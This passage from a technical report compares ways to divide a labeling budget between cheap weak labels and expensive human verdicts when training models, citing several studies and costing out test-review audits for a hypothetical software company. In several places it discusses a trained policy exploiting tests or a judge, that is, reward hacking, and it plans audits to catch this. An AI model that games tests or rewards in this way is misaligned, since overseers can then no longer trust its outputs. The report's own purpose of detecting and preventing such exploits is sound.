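| $17 | 100% | 170 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 1,217 | 135 | 53% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 421 | 983 | 96% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 100% | 87% |

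Mallen and Belrose call the smallest budgets *quantity-dominant*. These budgets cover only a few dozen good labels, which is too few to train the model, so ten weak labels are a better buy than one good one. In the *mixed* regime, the company can afford so many weak labels that more would add little, so good labels add more per dollar. With a budget of $257, about half of the money goes to good labels, which make up only a tenth of the total. The largest budgets are *quality-dominant* because good labels alone can bring the model close to the best performance they can produce.

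The upper end of the mixed regime is uncertain. In their text, Mallen and Belrose average over five tasks and recommend buying only good labels from $1,024 upward. Their table averages over three tasks, and its best mixture at $1,025 still has 30% weak labels. The difference matters little in practice because those weak labels cost only about $42.

The prices also leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model before it could supply weak ones. At these prices, those labels would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. A company faces this cost if it has to train a judge, but not if it already has a proxy, such as a test suite.

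### What moves the boundaries

Better weak labels make the mixed regime less pronounced, because they leave less to correct with good labels. Mallen and Belrose saw this when they took weak labels from a 4-billion-parameter model instead of the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Changing the price of weak labels had little effect on the general pattern.

Larger models need fewer good labels. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, neither 256 nor 1,024 good labels reliably brought out what Llama-3 8B knew, but both amounts brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, and weak labels didn't help it at any budget tested. The comparison with the Llama models is loose because GPT-4o-mini had already had more training and kept its original output layer, but it suggests that the mixed regime occurs at smaller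 budgets in larger models.

The company can also choose which examples get good labels. With *uncertainty sampling*, it trains on weak labels first, then buys good labels for the examples where the model's prediction is closest to 50%. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget but made no difference at $1,025 or above. The company also has to wait for labels between the two stages. Putting two weakly labeled examples in each prompt was easier and raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65 and from 82% to 84% at $1,025.

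These results come from classification, where the weak labels have fixed errors. The advice to spend a small budget entirely on weak labels is dangerous if those labels are a reward the model can exploit, because no later stage of good labels would correct the exploit. Mallen and Belrose expect reinforcement learning to pose further difficulties, because the model has to find good outputs for itself.

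### A wider price gap

The mixed regime is harder to find with newer models and real prices. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on pairs of responses with a label for the better one. They estimated that a human-labeled pair cost $1.30. A pair written by one model and labeled by another cost about $0.01 for helpful conversation and $0.02 for summaries. The price of human labels varies a lot. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which covers trained reward models, annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

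Most of the benefit of synthetic pairs came from the first few hundred dollars. For human pairs, $1,000 bought only 769, which had little effect on most of the models. Human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only on helpfulness for two of the three models. On summaries, it never matched it. More synthetic data could also do harm. When the synthetic budget rose from $400 to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness, judged by another model, fell from 87.6% to 79.4%. The share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence, which a developer can check without labels, rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

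Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% of it on human pairs. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56% with these mixtures, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Mallen and Belrose, because the two experiments mixed different kinds of data. In the earlier one, good and weak labels answered the same kind of question, and the model trained on the good ones last. Here, the human and synthetic pairs contained different conversations and responses, and went into a single training run. The human labels also weren't always trustworthy. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit scores did worse than untrained ones. A company should therefore check that its expensive labels are better for its purpose before dividing its budget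 on that assumption.

Small amounts of human data also made Qwen worse at summaries. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

### Choosing the items that people label

A developer can send each item to a person or a model, depending on which is likely to be needed, instead of dividing the money in fixed proportions. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) did this for two datasets of response pairs, HH-RLHF (conversations) and TL;DR (summaries).

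GPT-4o first labels every pair. A reward model then trains on those labels and scores both responses in each pair. If the response GPT-4o chose scores much higher than the other, the label is probably right. If it scores much lower, the label is probably wrong, and the method reverses it without human review. People label the pairs just above that lowest range, where the score gap is a less reliable sign of an error. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the GPT-4o labels most likely to be right, and the process repeats.

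When people labeled 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose to 89.6%, from 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labeled 7%. Each human label added about 16 times as much accuracy as a label on a randomly chosen pair on HH-RLHF, and about five times as much on TL;DR. HH-RLHF annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time, so the reference labels in this test were probably cleaner than ordinary human labels.

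The researchers then used the final reward model to label all the pairs and trained a language model on them. The table shows how often its responses beat those of a model without this training.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

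In Xu and colleagues' method, accuracy kept rising as people labeled a larger share of the data, though more and more slowly. Having people label all the data without the method did worse than having them label 6% or 7% with it. This looks like a peak at an intermediate mixture, but Xu and colleagues attribute it to their filtering, which also removed noisy labels.

Giving each human label more weight helped only up to a point. The reward model learned more when each human-labeled pair appeared an intermediate number of times in the training data than when it appeared once or eight times. Without repetition and filtering, human labels barely improved accuracy. After five rounds on HH-RLHF, it was 75.8%, compared with 75.7% without human labels and 87.7% with the full method. A company that buys good labels and adds them to its training data without these steps could waste nearly all of the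 money.

Other methods predict more directly where a cheap label is wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, follow Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* (2025) in buying human labels for selected comparisons and leaving the rest to AI. They compare a small model's prediction with the average prediction of three stronger ones. Suppose the small model gives an 80% chance that a user prefers response A, and the stronger ones give 30%. If the stronger models are right, the small model's expected squared error is

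0.3 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46.

If they had given 90%, the error would be 0.10, and a human label would be worth much less. The method also prioritizes people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained policy closed 75% to 86% of the gap between using all-AI labels and using all-true labels. The users were simulated, so real people might be harder to predict.

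A developer may also want a guarantee that the error rate in the finished labels stays below a set limit. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) route easy questions to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model, and the most uncertain to people. To set the two cutoffs, they buy correct labels for part of a calibration set, estimate the error rate for each pair of cutoffs, and add a margin for chance. They then choose the cheapest pair that stays under the limit. On competition math, this cut costs by 78.5% compared with having people label everything, with an error rate below 5%.

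The guarantee needs enough calibration labels. Even if they all agree with the cheap label, it takes 59 of them to be 95% confident that the cheap label's error rate is below 5%. The simplest margin Zeng and colleagues describe depends on the spread of the observed errors, so it would be zero if no errors were observed, however small the sample. Routing by uncertainty also misses confident mistakes, such as an exploit that the tests always accept.

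### Buying a labeler instead of labels

Trusted labels can also train a program that labels or filters the rest of the data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used 500 labeled pairs to train a probe on a model's internal activations. The probe then labeled up to 50,000 more pairs. Training on the probe's labels worked better than training on the 500 pairs directly. In two of three settings, it also beat training on 50 to 100 times as many real labels.

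The probe was right only 57% to 62% of the time on HH-RLHF, close to the rate at which annotators agree. Its advantage over using a model as a judge depended on the dataset. On HH-RLHF, no judge tested did better than about chance. On Nectar, a 14-billion-parameter judge was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a small model's probe.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the trusted labels to train a filter, a small network that predicts from a weak model's internal state whether the weak model's answer is right. A stronger model then trains only on the answers with the highest scores. With Qwen3-0.6B as the weak model, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was 77.3% before training, 83.8% after training on randomly chosen weak answers, 84.9% with the filter, and 85.2% after training on correct answers. Training on randomly chosen answers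 therefore produced most of the gain, and the filter closed most of the remaining gap between random and correct answers.

The filter's labels came from a different dataset than the one it filtered. This suggests the software company could use old verdicts from a well-reviewed project to filter test results on a new one. But the filters worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

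### Rules based on price

For measuring an average score, a formula gives the best share of outputs to review. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, start from the corrected average used in prediction-powered inference. Let c be the price of a proxy score divided by the price of a verdict, V the variance of the verdicts, and E the mean squared difference between the two. The best share is

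f = √( c × E/(V − E) )

as long as E is below V/(1 + c). Otherwise the proxy is too inaccurate to help, and every output should get a verdict.

Suppose a verdict costs $20 and a judge's score costs $0.02, so c is 0.001. Take the judge from the earlier example, which is wrong on 16% of answers from a model that is right 70% of the time. E is then 0.16 and V is 0.21, so the company should review 5.7% of the outputs. The resulting estimate has 21% less variance than the company would get by spending the same money on verdicts alone. If a score cost $2, the formula would give 57%, but the company would do slightly better without the judge. If the model improved to 90% while the judge's two error rates stayed the same, E would exceed V, and the judge would not help in this untuned version.

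The company can also concentrate reviews on outputs where the judge is likely to be wrong. Each output's chance of review should then be proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, up to a maximum of 100%. If the judge errs on 36% of patches to the payment system and 4% of other patches, a payment patch should be three times as likely to be reviewed, even though the judge is nine times as likely to get it wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues found this most useful when outputs vary a lot in difficulty, but the company first has to learn where the judge errs. Both rules minimize noise for a fixed set of outputs, and neither accounts for a policy that learns to produce outputs the judge gets wrong.

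An expert can also give a cheaper kind of answer. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a budget for items that each come with two free AI answers. A person can either say which is closer to the truth or work out the true answer, which costs ρ times as much. The choice depends on how much of the variation in the quantity of interest each source explains. Call this e₃ for the AI answers alone, e₂ when the comparison is added, and e₁ when the true answer is added. The best plan includes some comparisons if

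ρ > (e₁ − e₃)/(e₂ − e₃).

For example, suppose these values are 2, 4 and 10. A true answer then adds 8 and a comparison adds 2, for a ratio of 4. If a full review costs $20 and a quick comparison costs $4, ρ is 5, so the company should buy some comparisons. But it can't buy only comparisons, because if true answers contain any information that comparisons lack, the variance grows without limit as the share of true answers approaches zero.

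Dong and colleagues tested the method by estimating how hedging words relate to the politeness of online requests. Its confidence intervals were narrower than those from spending the whole budget on true labels, and no less reliable. But the method first used 1,000 fully labeled requests, not counted in the budget, to work out the division. The comparisons also contained no errors, because the researchers computed them from the true scores.

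### What an audit costs

The audit thresholds from the running example translate directly into money. Suppose the policy writes 100,000 patches during training and each review costs $20.

| Review plan | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the company's current rate | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| 3.8%, each verdict counts five times | 3,846 | $77,000 |
| 16.7%, all grades count equally | 16,667 | $333,000 |
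| 25%, less accurate reviewers (Jt = 0.6) | 25,000 | $500,000 |

At half an hour per review, the 16.7% audit would take one engineer more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The less accurate reviewers would be better value only if they cost less than $13.33 per patch.

The apparent $256,000 saving from giving verdicts extra weight applies to plans that only reach the point where exploits stop gaining. To make progress beyond that point, the company might review 20% of patches at equal weight, for $400,000. Reviewing 4.8% at five times the weight has the same average effect but requires about 2.4 times as many patches. The company would then need roughly 11,400 reviews, for $229,000. Extra weight therefore cuts the reviewing cost by about 43%, but the company pays for more computation.

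### A procedure for a small budget

Suppose the software company has $40,000, enough for 2,000 verdicts. It can't put them all into training, because it also needs to find out what is wrong with the tests, compare settings, and watch for new exploits. One reasonable division is:

| Purpose | Verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sample | 300 | $6,000 |
| Training, or repairing the reward | 700 | $14,000 |
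| Comparing settings | 400 | $8,000 |
| Fresh audits | 600 | $12,000 |

**The pilot should measure the proxy's bias.** Half of its patches can come from the starting policy and half from a copy trained briefly on the tests alone, in which exploits that were rare at first have had time to become more common. If exploits make up 5% of the second policy's patches, a review of 150 of those patches is almost certain to include one. The engineers should record why each wrong patch passed, because the next decision depends on it. Rerunning the tests also shows which errors are random, without requiring more verdicts from the engineers.

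**The best use of the trusted labels depends on the kind of error.** If errors are random, the company mostly needs more attempts per bug. If exploits share a pattern, it needs a correction or filter. If each exploit is different, it has to rely on mixing. With 700 verdicts spread over 100,000 patches, each verdict would have to count more than 28 times as much as a test result to reach the threshold. At equal weight, 700 verdicts are enough for only about 4,200 patches, so a shorter training run or better tests may be a wiser choice.

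**The company should hold out some verdicts for tuning the weight.** Each new setting produces a policy that writes new patches, and those need new reviews, so the company can't reuse old verdicts the way it could reuse labeled examples to test a classifier. With 400 verdicts, it can review 100 patches from each of four policies. If about 70% of the patches are good, the difference between two policies' shares of good patches has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The company can reliably detect only large differences, so the four settings should be far apart.

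The company should reserve the last 600 verdicts for fresh audits during training, in ten rounds of 60 randomly chosen patches. If exploits have reached 5% of patches, each round has a 95% chance of catching at least one. It should keep these verdicts out of the reward. If a round turns up a new exploit, the company should stop training, return to a version of the policy from before the exploit spread, and use any remaining training verdicts to correct the exploit.
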